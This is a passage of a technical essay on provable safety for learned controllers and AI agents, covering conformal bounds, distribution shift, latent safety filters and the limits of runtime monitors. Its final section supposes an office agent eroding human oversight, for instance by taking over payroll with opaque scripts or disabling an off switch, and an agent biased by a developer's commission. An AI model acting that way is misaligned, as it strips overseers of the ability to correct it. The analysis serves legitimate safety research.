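To turn this band into a guarantee, the engineer has to assume that the true function belongs to a restricted class. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives two such assumptions. The first is that the unknown part of the dynamics lies in a space of functions built from the kernel and has a norm below some number B, which roughly limits how sharply it can vary. The second is that the function is a random sample from the Gaussian process. Brakes that fade gradually with heat may fit either assumption, but brakes that fail abruptly at a certain temperature may fit neither, and no measurement below that temperature would reveal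 the failure.

A correct bound can also be too loose to be very useful. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three bounds in the same safe-control task, subtracting each from the learned estimate and allowing each a failure probability of 0.001. A 2013 bound gave the lowest success rate, while the two newer ones did substantially better even with little data.

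Another approach is to keep a *confidence set* of all the dynamics that fit the data well enough, and require safety under all of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates this by drawing finitely many candidate dynamics from a Gaussian process and enforcing the constraints on each. A lemma gives a sufficient number of samples for safety to carry over to the true dynamics with high probability, but that number can be large. Baheri and Wei build a confidence set for a language-model agent from its logs.

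Confidence sets depend on the data covering the situations the system will meet. Where data are missing, a sound set stays wide and the filter permits very little. A learned model without such a set gives no warning that data are missing. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, points out in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) that learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the system operates mostly where coverage is poor, its error can be arbitrarily large. Dietterich gives the example of AdvSim, a 2023 program that alters the movements of nearby vehicles in recorded traffic scenes to cause trouble for a self-driving system. Collisions rose by 376%, and retraining on the altered scenes brought them down to 17.7% of cases.

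*Conformal prediction* needs no assumption about the shape of the dynamics. The engineer makes, say, 99 test runs, records the largest model error in each, and sets r to the 90th smallest of these errors. If the next run is *exchangeable* with the test runs, meaning that all 100 could be reordered without changing any probabilities, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of staying within r.

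Exchangeability is a demanding condition, and the method also needs a lot of data when the tolerated risk is small. With n test runs, the smallest failure probability it can certify is 1/(n + 1). Dietterich uses one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. Certifying that figure with conformal prediction alone, using hour-long test runs, would take more than 11,000 years of driving.

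### How a filter changes its own data

The test runs came from a particular driver. Once the engineer puts r into the filter, the filter brakes where that driver did not, and the car passes through combinations of speed and distance that the test runs may have missed. The filter depends on r, r depends on which states the car visits, and those states depend on the filter. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the resulting change an *endogenous distribution shift* because the system's own controller causes it.

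Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a case in which this shift makes a safe system unsafe. The state is a single number x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. In the model, an action u changes x at the rate u, so positive actions increase x. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, which means positive actions actually decrease it. During the test runs the controller always applies −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The model error stays below about 1.34 in 90% of these two-second runs, and the engineer uses that value as r.

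With this bound, the filter rejects the action −0.3 because the model predicts it will lower x. It substitutes a positive action of at least 0.84, which the model predicts will raise x. In the real system x falls, and every run leaves the safe set within a second. The model error exceeds 1.34 in every run.

A model that gets the direction of the controls wrong is an extreme case that most engineers would notice. The conformal calculation would not have alerted them, though, because its bound was correct for the runs it came from. Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests learned filters on a controller that broke the safety rule in 46% of 50 trials without a filter. Two of the filters reduced violations, but the results did not follow the expected trend. According to the paper, the likely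 causes are the small number of trials and the filters taking over at different thresholds in deployment than during data collection.

The repair that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose is to change the filter in steps. After each round of runs, the engineer computes the conformal bound q for the current filter, then chooses the next margin so that

r_next ≥ q + M

where M limits how much the model error can grow because of the change in the filter. Their guarantee then holds for each new filter before anyone deploys it.

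To compute M, the engineer must know a limit on how sharply the true dynamics can change when the state or action changes slightly. This is a weaker requirement than knowing the dynamics themselves, and it is often reasonable for vehicles. The multiplier in M grows exponentially with the length of a run, so the bound can be very conservative over long tasks. The engineer may instead estimate the multiplier from data, with somewhat less confidence in the result.

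### Two simulations with agents that react

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea on other agents that respond to the controller. In one simulation, a car drives past a pedestrian who moves away from it, a reaction the car's prediction deliberately leaves out. The planner draws a tube of radius r around the predicted path and keeps the car at least 0.8 distance units outside it. The goal is for the pedestrian to stay inside the tube in 90% of runs, and each round provides 1,000 runs for calibrating r.

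When the planner recalculated the radius r from the latest runs but added nothing for the change in its own behaviour, coverage (the share of pedestrians inside the tube) dropped to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once r had settled. Keeping r fixed at about 0.54 gave the car routes that scored better on its planning objective, but coverage again fell to near zero. With the extra term M to account for the change in behaviour, r settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target. These figures describe failures of the statistical bound, which are more frequent than collisions because a pedestrian who leaves the tube is not necessarily hit.

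The other simulation puts one quadcopter among five others. Its radius starts at 8 metres, and the first conformal bound comes out at about 1.31. With a sensitivity of 0.6 between the radius and the other agents' behaviour, the update rule gives

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/(1 + 0.6) ≈ 3.82 metres

After a few more rounds the radius was close to 1 metre, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. The proof that the radius converges requires a sensitivity below one third, so the theorem did not guarantee the convergence seen in the later rounds.

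No collisions occurred in this test under any of the four update rules, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained together to avoid collisions, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the filter changed. The test provides little evidence about agents with other aims.

Some methods give up a guarantee for each individual round and instead adjust the bound as errors occur. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proves that the long-run proportion of errors in its bound is at most the chosen rate. Its method uses early tasks to calibrate the filter for later ones. A long-run guarantee doesn't directly establish that the bound holds after any particular update, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes about another method.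 That may be acceptable if mistakes do little harm, but an office agent with a long-run error rate of 1% could still delete the company's database in its first week.

### What changes in an open environment

The simulated pedestrian follows the same rule in every round, but a supplier in the office may learn from earlier exchanges and bargain differently next time. A fraudster who works out that the agent pays invoices below $1,000 without a second check will send invoices for $990. Past runs are then misleading as well as incomplete, because the fraudster has deliberately chosen a case that differs from them where the agent is vulnerable.

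The limit on abruptness also looks doubtful. Two emails may differ only by the word "not" and get opposite replies. An engineer could set the limit high enough to allow for this, but M would then be so large that the filter permitted almost nothing.

Software updates break exchangeability even when no one reacts to the agent. Suppose the company's file service releases a new version in which "archive" deletes a file after thirty days. The agent's logs now describe the old version, even if neither the agent nor its filter has changed. The operators can recalibrate if they know about the update and have a safe place to collect new runs. The conformal rule requires at least nine new runs for a finite bound at 90% and at least 99 at 99%.

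A conformal bound can allow for unusually large errors of a type that the test runs contain. But it gives no probability for a new type of event that became possible only after the engineer made those runs.

### Dietterich's argument about open worlds

Dietterich turned this difficulty into a general argument in a comment on David Manheim's online post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. His comment is short and leaves one premise unstated, but it can be set out like this:

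1. For a controller to be cautious at the right moments, the system must estimate its own uncertainty accurately.
2. Accurate estimates are available for ordinary variation of the kind the training data contain. Dietterich considers that problem solved. For events outside the data, the system must first detect that they are new.
3. Detecting novelty requires an internal representation that keeps unfamiliar things apart from familiar ones.
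4. Nobody can guarantee that a representation will do this for things nobody has yet seen.
5. In an open world, such things keep turning up. This is the unstated premise, though Dietterich mentions toddlers, kangaroos and the new types of personal transport that companies keep bringing to market.

He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would have to quantify the model's epistemic uncertainty perfectly.

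The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Dietterich presents as a belief. His 2025 lecture includes some evidence from a network trained on six of the ten classes in a standard set of small photographs. Images from the other four classes mostly landed near the centre of the network's internal space, away from the known classes, but some fell inside the known classes' clusters. A detector that relied on this representation could not have identified those images as new.

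The problem will probably persist, although one network's failure does not prove that it is unavoidable. A network learns to keep the features that help with its training task and can discard the rest. If a new situation differs from a familiar one only in a discarded feature, downstream components cannot distinguish the two. Dietterich recommends larger models trained on more varied data because they discard less, but designers still can't know which discarded features will matter later.

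The word "perfect" sets a stricter requirement than a proof needs. A safety filter can overestimate its uncertainty by any amount and still be safe, though it becomes less useful. The robot in the unmapped building was safe without any estimate of what the building contained. A better argument would be that the error bound must never be too small, and that past data alone cannot establish this when new kinds of events may occur. This still rules out a proof based on data alone, but not one based on physical limits or on restrictions that engineers build into the system.

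### Manheim's narrower claim

Manheim, whose post defended formal proof in the physical world, agreed with Dietterich about the general case but denied that Dietterich's point undermined his own example, a self-driving car that does not *cause* accidents. The car runs on formally verified basic software, and its sensors have measured failure rates. A neural network may do the driving, but simple verified code restricts its output to actions allowed by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for responsible driving. If other road users obey the rules and nobody leaps into the road, the car causes an accident only if its sensors are wrong. The amended post also excludes meteor strikes and lightning.

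This claim narrows the failure set from all collisions to those that are the car's fault. That is sensible for cars, because nobody can promise that a reckless driver won't hit them, and traffic law already assigns responsibility. But the narrower guarantee offers less protection to a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

Another commenter objected that the road might be more slippery than the system's braking estimate allowed for, the error that made the car hit the wall at 6 metres per second. Manheim replied that he had counted such problems under traditional engineering analysis, which uses measured failure rates. That is reasonable for brakes, which manufacturers can test by the thousand. It doesn't help with the office agent, because suppliers' replies have no comparable failure rates, and no equivalent of traffic law settles who is at fault in most of the agent's tasks.

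During the exchange, Dietterich, the critic, suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim used the phrase in his title and credited Dietterich. He also corrected a sentence that said such cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors failed, changing the verb to "cause".

The label makes no system safer, but it does make clear that the guarantee is conditional, which the word "provable" tends to obscure. Dietterich's measure of progress is more useful because it can distinguish between two proofs that look equally impressive. One proof might assume that the brakes deliver at least 4 metres per second per second, which a mechanic can check, while the other assumes that the logs represent everything that happens, which nobody can check.

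### Conservative models and monitors

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a family of proposals that derive safety guarantees from formal models of the world. Andrew Dickson had objected that such proofs concern a model and not the world itself. The post replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, through *sound over-approximation*. For instance, a model may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting its value. It can also leave open which of several probability distributions is the right one. A proof that covers everything the model allows also covers the real system, provided the real system stays within those bounds.

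The car's braking range of 4 to 5 is already an over-approximation of this kind, so a guarantee doesn't require perfect knowledge of the dynamics. But someone still has to justify the 4, or the 50 degrees. The justification is most convincing when the limit is built into the system. If the bank blocks the office agent from spending more than $500 a day, no supplier, fraudster or unforeseen event can make it spend more, as long as the bank's software works. For a supplier's reaction to an email, the only bound that is certainly sound may be "anything at all", which leads back to Hsu and colleagues' model, in which no state is safe.

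Defenders of guarantees add a *runtime monitor*, which compares predictions with observations while the system runs and switches to a more conservative policy when they diverge. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers simulated the bat's soft rubber with three springs. This approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted and switch to a backup controller.

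A monitor helps only if it detects the error while the system can still recover. If the car with worn brakes first brakes at 45 metres, a monitor will soon measure a deceleration of 4 instead of 5, but the car already needed 50 metres to stop. If the car taps its brakes at 120 metres, the same monitor detects the problem in time, and the filter can switch to d − v²/8. Engineers can sometimes arrange such tests in advance. The office agent can try a new version of the file service on a dummy folder, but it can't test how a supplier would react to an insulting message without sending one.

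Dietterich's fourth premise also applies to monitors, since no method detects all novelty. Some dangerous events leave the monitored quantities looking normal. Dietterich describes a car that must keep 2 metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car passes at the required distance and its records show no problem. To detect the near miss, the monitor would need a causal model of what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

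Dietterich nevertheless wants more monitoring. Following Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, he treats safety as something people have to maintain after deployment by looking for anomalies and near misses, diagnosing them and redesigning the system. On this view, the controller includes the company and its regulators, and the disturbances include budget cuts and departing staff as well as new kinds of vehicle.

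## Does the guarantee survive when the state is too large to enumerate?

An engineer who knows the dynamics exactly may still be unable to compute the safe set, because the state has too many variables. The grid program for the car stores one value for every combination of distance and speed. At 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 cells. A grid for three variables has a million cells, and one for six has a trillion, or four terabytes at four bytes each. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have 10²⁸ cells. Control theorists call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

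*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit for grid methods at about five variables, one fewer than Hsu and colleagues do. Other researchers have reached seven with very coarse grids, but numerical errors then build up quickly.

A control barrier function needs no grid while the machine is running. The filter evaluates h and its slope only at the current state, and its quadratic program has one unknown for each control input, or about seven for the arm. The size of the state space matters when the engineer has to find h, because the barrier condition must hold everywhere on the edge of the safe set. That edge is a curve for the car, where a line of algebra covers all of it, but a 13-dimensional surface for the arm. Without a suitable formula, the engineer would have to check that surface point by point, on a grid of about 10²⁶ cells.

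### Splitting the system into parts

Engineers can sometimes divide a large problem into several small ones. Bansal and Tomlin describe a chase in which a pursuer tries to make two other vehicles crash, either into it or into each other. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes nine variables for the three vehicles. Any two vehicles need only three variables, because only their relative position and heading matter. With 100 cells per variable, three grids of a million cells each can then replace one grid of 10¹⁸.

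The usual approximation counts a state as unsafe if it is unsafe for at least one pair of vehicles, but this misses some dangerous states. In one of Bansal and Tomlin's simulations, the pursuer started from a position that was safe for every pair, yet it forced the other two vehicles to collide despite their best efforts. Correct safety proofs for each pair therefore did not establish that the three vehicles were safe together.

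The small proofs fail to combine because each one may rely on a different action. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, and a truck is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The truck cannot go faster, and it can brake at only 2.5 metres per second per second. The car is safe from the wall because it can brake fully, and safe from the truck because it can hold its speed, but it can't do both. Even if the truck brakes at the same moment as the car, it needs 80 metres to stop and has only 60 before the wall.

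Splitting preserves the proof if the parts do not interact, or if the engineer shows that every state has an action that satisfies all of them. The office agent could face the same conflict if one rule forbids overdrawing the account and another forbids missing a payment deadline.

### A neural network in place of the grid

DeepReach replaces the table of grid values with a neural network that takes a state and a time and estimates the value function V. Nobody has the correct values to train it on, so Bansal and Tomlin use the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They consider a fixed period, at the end of which V must equal the margin l. The training program draws random states and times and penalises the network for any difference from l at the end of the period and any failure to satisfy the equation before then. Training starts at the end of the period and works backwards.

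The equation contains the slopes of V, so the network has to approximate these accurately too. Networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit whose slope changes in abrupt steps, failed to find the correct solution even with three variables. Bansal and Tomlin use sine waves instead.

Bansal and Tomlin tested the method on a two-vehicle chase with a known solution. With three variables and 16 hours of training, the network's unsafe set differed from the correct one by 0.43% of the volume. Training on a six-variable description of the same chase took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy, and the nine-variable chase took 20 hours. The training effort seems to depend more on how complicated the value function is than on the number of variables. They still don't expect to beat the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that many robots have value functions with a simpler underlying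 structure.

The proof fails at this step. V ≥ 0 proves safety only if V solves the equation everywhere, but the network solves it approximately, at points sampled in training. The network may therefore give some doomed states a positive value, and Bansal and Tomlin concede that such errors make theoretical guarantees difficult.

### Learning the value function by trial

Reinforcement learning in a simulator also avoids the grid. It normally adds up rewards, but here a neural network has to learn the smallest margin that lies ahead. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use an equation that Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019:

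V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min { l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The second part is the earlier equation for V without a disturbance. The first part mixes in the present margin, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The mixing ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also changes that solution. The car at 20 metres per second and 35 metres from the wall cannot avoid hitting it, and its true value is −5. With γ = 0.99 the new equation gives about −4.3, which is still negative. With γ = 0.9 it gives +2.0, so a filter would wrongly classify the car as safe. Engineers therefore need a γ very close to 1.

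Convergence is certain only if the program updates every state exactly, which would require the grid again. A network generalises from the states it has seen, with some error. Nakamura and colleagues measured this error on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. The car's state consists of only three numbers, so they could also compute the exact safe set. They picked 250 starting states from which a perfect controller would avoid the obstacle. The learned fallback failed to avoid it from four of them, even though it had the true state and had trained with the true dynamics.

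### Checking the network by sampling

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, recover a weaker guarantee by testing. They draw N independent starting states from the set the network classifies as safe, simulate the learned fallback from each, and count the failures. The number of trials does not depend on the number of state variables.

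Suppose all N trials succeed. If the true failure rate were ε, the probability of N successes would be (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ln(1/δ)/N

So after N successful trials, the failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/N with confidence 1 − δ. With a million successful trials and δ at one in a million, the bound is about 1.4 in 100,000, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Lowering δ to one in a trillion only doubles the bound, but a bound ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many trials.

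Conformal prediction gives a smaller figure for the same trials, about one in a million, because it averages over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods give the same bound once the engineer requires a particular confidence level.

Their general formula also allows some failures. In the nine-variable problem with three vehicles, allowing none gave a certified volume of 0.56 at 99.999% safety. Allowing some lowered the safety level to 99.974% and raised the volume to 0.81. In another simulation, a rocket had to reach its landing zone without entering no-go zones, and no part of the network's safe set reached 99.99% safety. Lin and Bansal could certify a region at that level only after retraining the network on the outcomes of simulated flights.

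These figures hold only for the simulated dynamics and the distribution from which the engineer drew the starting states. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

A low failure rate can also hide a wide dangerous region when the state has many variables. Suppose the certified set is a nine-dimensional cube and the engineer samples it evenly. A smaller cube with sides 29% as long takes up only about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the volume, so the bound on the failure rate could hold even if every state in the smaller cube were a failure. In two dimensions, a square with the same share of the area would have sides only 0.4% as long. A controller with a task to complete doesn't visit states evenly, and if the quickest route to its goal passes through the smaller cube, it may enter that cube on every run.

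### Computing the safe set from images

So far, an engineer has chosen the state variables. For a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody knows which few numbers would describe the bag, and a single colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues instead use state variables learned by a neural network.

The world model has two parts. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and a transition model predicts how z changes after an action. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as the margin function. The learning program then solves the equation for V using only the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause any real spills at this stage. The resulting value function and fallback take images as input.

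They first repeated the car experiment with images and the car's heading in place of the true state. The latent state had 544 numbers, compared with three in the true state. The fallback kept the car safe when it started from 240 of the 250 starting states, down from 246 with the true state.

In a second simulation, a robot arm has to pick up a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recording, the red blocks began to tip at step 14 and had fallen over by step 28. The classifier flagged only the final image, but the value function was already negative at step 14, so it detected that failure was unavoidable before the blocks had fallen. A red block fell in 36% of runs without a filter and in 20% with the latent filter. Nakamura and colleagues also tested SQRL, a method that estimates the risk of failure and overrides actions above a chosen threshold. At its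 stricter setting, SQRL failed in 22% of runs but left 70% unfinished, while the latent filter left none unfinished. Each method had 50 runs, so the 20% and 22% failure rates differ by one run.

The hardware test used a world model trained on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm with a red bag of Skittles, including 150 in which sweets spilled. It applied the filter to a controller deliberately trained to lift the bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. By Lin and Bansal's formula, four failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of just over 50%.

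The same filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags but not from two types of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the transition model mispredicted how they would move.

Nakamura and colleagues state that the method lacks formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. Even an exact solution would protect only against failures that the world model can predict. Their filter also needs a new value function for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this with a latent filter whose constraint can change while the robot is running.

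### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

A learned world model can make confident predictions about situations its training data don't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never show a car entering a forbidden region. The model predicts that a car entering the region will jump to a safe place outside it, so a filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

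Seo and colleagues also treat unfamiliar situations as failures. In the robot tasks, five small networks each predict the next latent state, and their disagreement measures how unfamiliar the situation is. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the state counts as a failure, and reachability analysis then finds actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, and on a real arm playing Jenga. For Jenga, they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had ended with the tower collapsing. The table gives failure rates for both groups' experiments, all of them measured.

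| Task | Runs per method | No filter | Latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green block between red ones (simulated) | 50 | 36% | 20% | not tested |
| Open bag of Skittles (real) | 15 | 73% | 26% | not tested |
| Middle block of three (simulated) | 1,000 | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Replayed Jenga collapses (real) | 50 | all, by selection | 82% | 8% |

Despite this improvement, the uncertainty-aware filter left more runs of the block-pulling task unfinished (8%, against 1% for the latent filter) and overrode more actions (about 38%, against 7%). Another version, which also reacted to ordinary randomness, lowered the failure rate to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

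Seo and colleagues' theorem limits only false alarms, in which the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, using recordings kept out of the training data. In the Jenga task, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps in a new recording of the same type stay below the threshold. The theorem does not limit how often the filter mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, which can lead the robot to knock over the tower.

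### Proofs about latent filters

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove a bound on the probability that a safety filter accepts a dangerous action. The engineer collects dangerous actions, meaning those after which the backup policy could no longer prevent a failure. A classifier gives each one a danger score, and the engineer sets the filter's threshold low enough to reject nearly all of them. If a new dangerous action is exchangeable with the collected ones, the filter accepts it with probability at most δ. With deterministic dynamics and a suitable backup policy, the probability that the system leaves the recoverable states in one step is then also at most δ. The bound holds even for a poor classifier, though the filter will then typically reject more safe actions. But the bound covers only one step, and the risk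 accumulates over a long run.

Proving the stronger claim that the real system stays safe if its latent state does requires two safety margins, which Mootz and colleagues take from earlier work. The first is proportional to the error in the latent dynamics. The second covers how much safety can differ between real states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. Computing either margin requires the true state, which a robot that works from images does not have.

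If an action is safe in one real state and dangerous in another that has the same latent state, the filter will be wrong about one of them, however well its designers train it. Suppose 90 safe situations and 10 dangerous ones share a latent state. To reject the action in the 10, the filter has to reject it in all 100. Training a second encoder on safety labels can help, because it may keep details that the first one dropped. Of the three designs that Mootz and colleagues compared in a visual navigation task, this one refused the fewest safe actions. The second encoder still can't recover anything that the robot's sensors did not record.

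### States the agent cannot see

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies safety constraints that depend on things a robot may not be able to observe, such as the temperature of a pan, which can look the same at 100 degrees as at 300. It tests a real robot on two tasks inspired by cooking. Control engineers already have methods for hidden variables that they know about. A *Kalman filter*, for instance, estimates a hidden quantity from noisy readings and tracks the estimate's uncertainty. A latent world model is not given a list of variables. It learns its state from recordings, and if these do not reveal the temperature, the latent state may omit it. The study proposes tests that detect such gaps before deployment, along with changes to the method that made the robot safer even when it had only a colour camera.

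An office agent, too, has hidden states that even a complete transcript of its work does not reveal. Suppose it sends a payment and the bank's server stops responding. The server may or may not have processed the payment, and the transcript is the same in both cases. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may go unpaid. A filter that requires safety in every state consistent with the transcript would therefore reject both options. Engineers can solve this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank ignore repeats. Trying again is then safe whether or not the first payment went through.

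A user's intentions are harder to deal with. An employee who asks the agent to delete old project files may be freeing up space or destroying evidence before an audit, and may use the same words in either case. The agent can ask for the reason, but a dishonest employee will give the same answer as an honest one. The company can make the deletion harmless by keeping backups that the agent cannot change or delete. If the employee instead asks for a list of customers' home addresses, the harm depends on what she does with the list, and a backup cannot undo that harm. A filter that has to be safe whatever her intentions are must refuse every such request, including the honest ones. If the filter relies on an estimate of how likely she is to be honest, the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

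## Can safety be defined as a set of states for open-ended tasks?

A safety filter can only keep an agent out of a failure set that someone has defined. For the car, it was enough to say that the distance to the wall must not fall below zero. The office agent can do many kinds of harm, and some are much harder to define than others. The difficulty depends on whether anyone can observe the harm, whether it shows in the present state or also depends on how the agent got there, and whether one run is enough to judge it.

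### From an overdrawn account to a loss of control

Suppose the company wants its bank balance never to fall below $10,000. The bank reports the balance, the rule depends on only that number in the present state, and a single run shows whether the agent broke it. The engineer still has to decide what to include in the state. If the account holds $15,000 and the agent has scheduled $8,000 of payments that it cannot cancel, the balance is above the limit today but will fall to $7,000. The engineer can fix this by including scheduled payments in the state.

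An irreversible deletion is also easy to observe, but the state of the disk does not show whether it was a failure. A folder of old contracts may be missing because a manager confirmed the deletion or because the agent misread an email. The filter therefore has to record the confirmation as part of the state, as Baheri and Wei's filter for a file-system agent does. The shield for the hot-water tank recorded the age of the valve's setting for the same reason.

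The engineer must also know which commands are irreversible. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, a server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the protocol calls these labels advisory, so a filter that relies on them will be wrong wherever the provider has mislabeled a tool. The paper also mentions POLAR, a 2026 guard that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. But irreversibility is a poor substitute for harm, because some harmless actions, such as sending a thank-you note, can't be undone.

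Misleading answers are harder to define as a set of states. A manager asks whether a supplier is reliable, and the agent truthfully replies that the supplier has never missed a delivery. But the supplier signed its contract last week and has had no deliveries due yet. Whether the answer misleads the manager depends on what she already knows and what she comes to believe. One could add her beliefs to the state and define the failure set as the states in which the agent has left her with a false belief, but no filter can measure her beliefs.

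Now suppose the agent recommends this supplier because the agent's developer earns a commission. Even complete knowledge of the manager's beliefs would not reveal the commission's influence. Detecting it would require comparing what the agent said with what it would have said without the commission, in a run that never happened.

The hardest case is an action that weakens people's ability to correct the agent later. Some of these actions are simple, such as removing a manager's administrator rights or disabling an off switch, and a filter can forbid them by name. Others take effect slowly. For example, an agent might take over the payroll with scripts that nobody else understands, and the two employees who used to do the work might then leave. Everything would look normal until someone tried to take the payroll back. The harm is that people can do less from the present state to correct the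 agent, even if they never try.

The car's safe set also depends on what the driver can still do, and engineers can calculate it because they know how brakes work. For the payroll, engineers would need to model how employees notice errors, how fast employees can relearn the work, and how the agent would respond when they tried.

### What a monitor can enforce

The theory of which rules a program can enforce by watching another program describes a rule as a set of permitted *runs*, where a run is the whole sequence of actions. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in the 1980s that every such rule combines two types, which *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines. A *safety property* forbids some bad thing. Once a run breaks it, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A *liveness property* requires some good thing to happen eventually. No finite part of a run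 can break it, because the good thing may still come.

"Never pay an invoice twice" is a safety property, and "pay every invoice eventually" is a liveness property. An agent that shuts down immediately satisfies the first but not the second. "Pay every invoice within 30 days" sounds like a liveness property but is a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 violates it permanently.

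Staying out of a failure set is always a safety property. Conversely, any safety property can be expressed as avoiding a set of states if the state records enough of the past, although the memory required may grow without limit.

Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a run and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties, because it has to decide from what has happened so far, and a run never reaches a point where it has definitely broken a liveness property. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to language-model agents. Ray's *gate* examines each tool call before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. The gate must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can do both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has the right kind of memory to recognise whether the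 run so far is acceptable.

To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, the gate needs a running total per recipient and a trustworthy clock. To enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", it needs one bit recording whether access has been revoked. It cannot enforce "every payment eventually leads to a confirmation". If the gate allows the payment, it cannot make the agent confirm afterward, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. An *edit automaton*, an older type of monitor, can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate has to decide on each call immediately. A company can avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment, because that requirement is a safety property.

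Ray's gate never has to look ahead, because the theory assumes that blocking a call has no outside effect and so cannot break a rule. This works for rules about the agent's own actions, but not for a minimum bank balance if the landlord also collects rent from the account. The gate would then need a safe set like the car's, in which the balance covers the rent on top of the minimum.

Even enforceable rules can be hard to check for mistakes. Ray considers a rule language with two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. Such a language can encode any computation, so no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. If counters only go up and each rule compares one of them with a fixed number, a program can always tell, though it may take a long time. Spending limits, quotas and revoked access can all be written in this simpler language.

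### Rules that compare runs

Suppose the company would pay up to $12,000 for a machine and does not want the seller to know this limit. The agent's emails to the seller must then not depend on the limit, a requirement security researchers call *noninterference*. We can't tell from a $9,000 offer alone whether it meets this requirement. We also need to know what the agent would have offered if the limit had been $10,000.

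*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) credits McLean with showing that noninterference is not a property of single runs. Average response time is not a property of single runs either. Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a rule that specifies which sets of runs are acceptable. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* notes that monitors generally cannot enforce rules that require examining several runs.

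Blocking can even leak information. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) explains that an attacker may learn something from the fact that a program stopped. If a filter blocks every offer above $12,000, the seller can infer the limit by raising the price until the agent stops responding.

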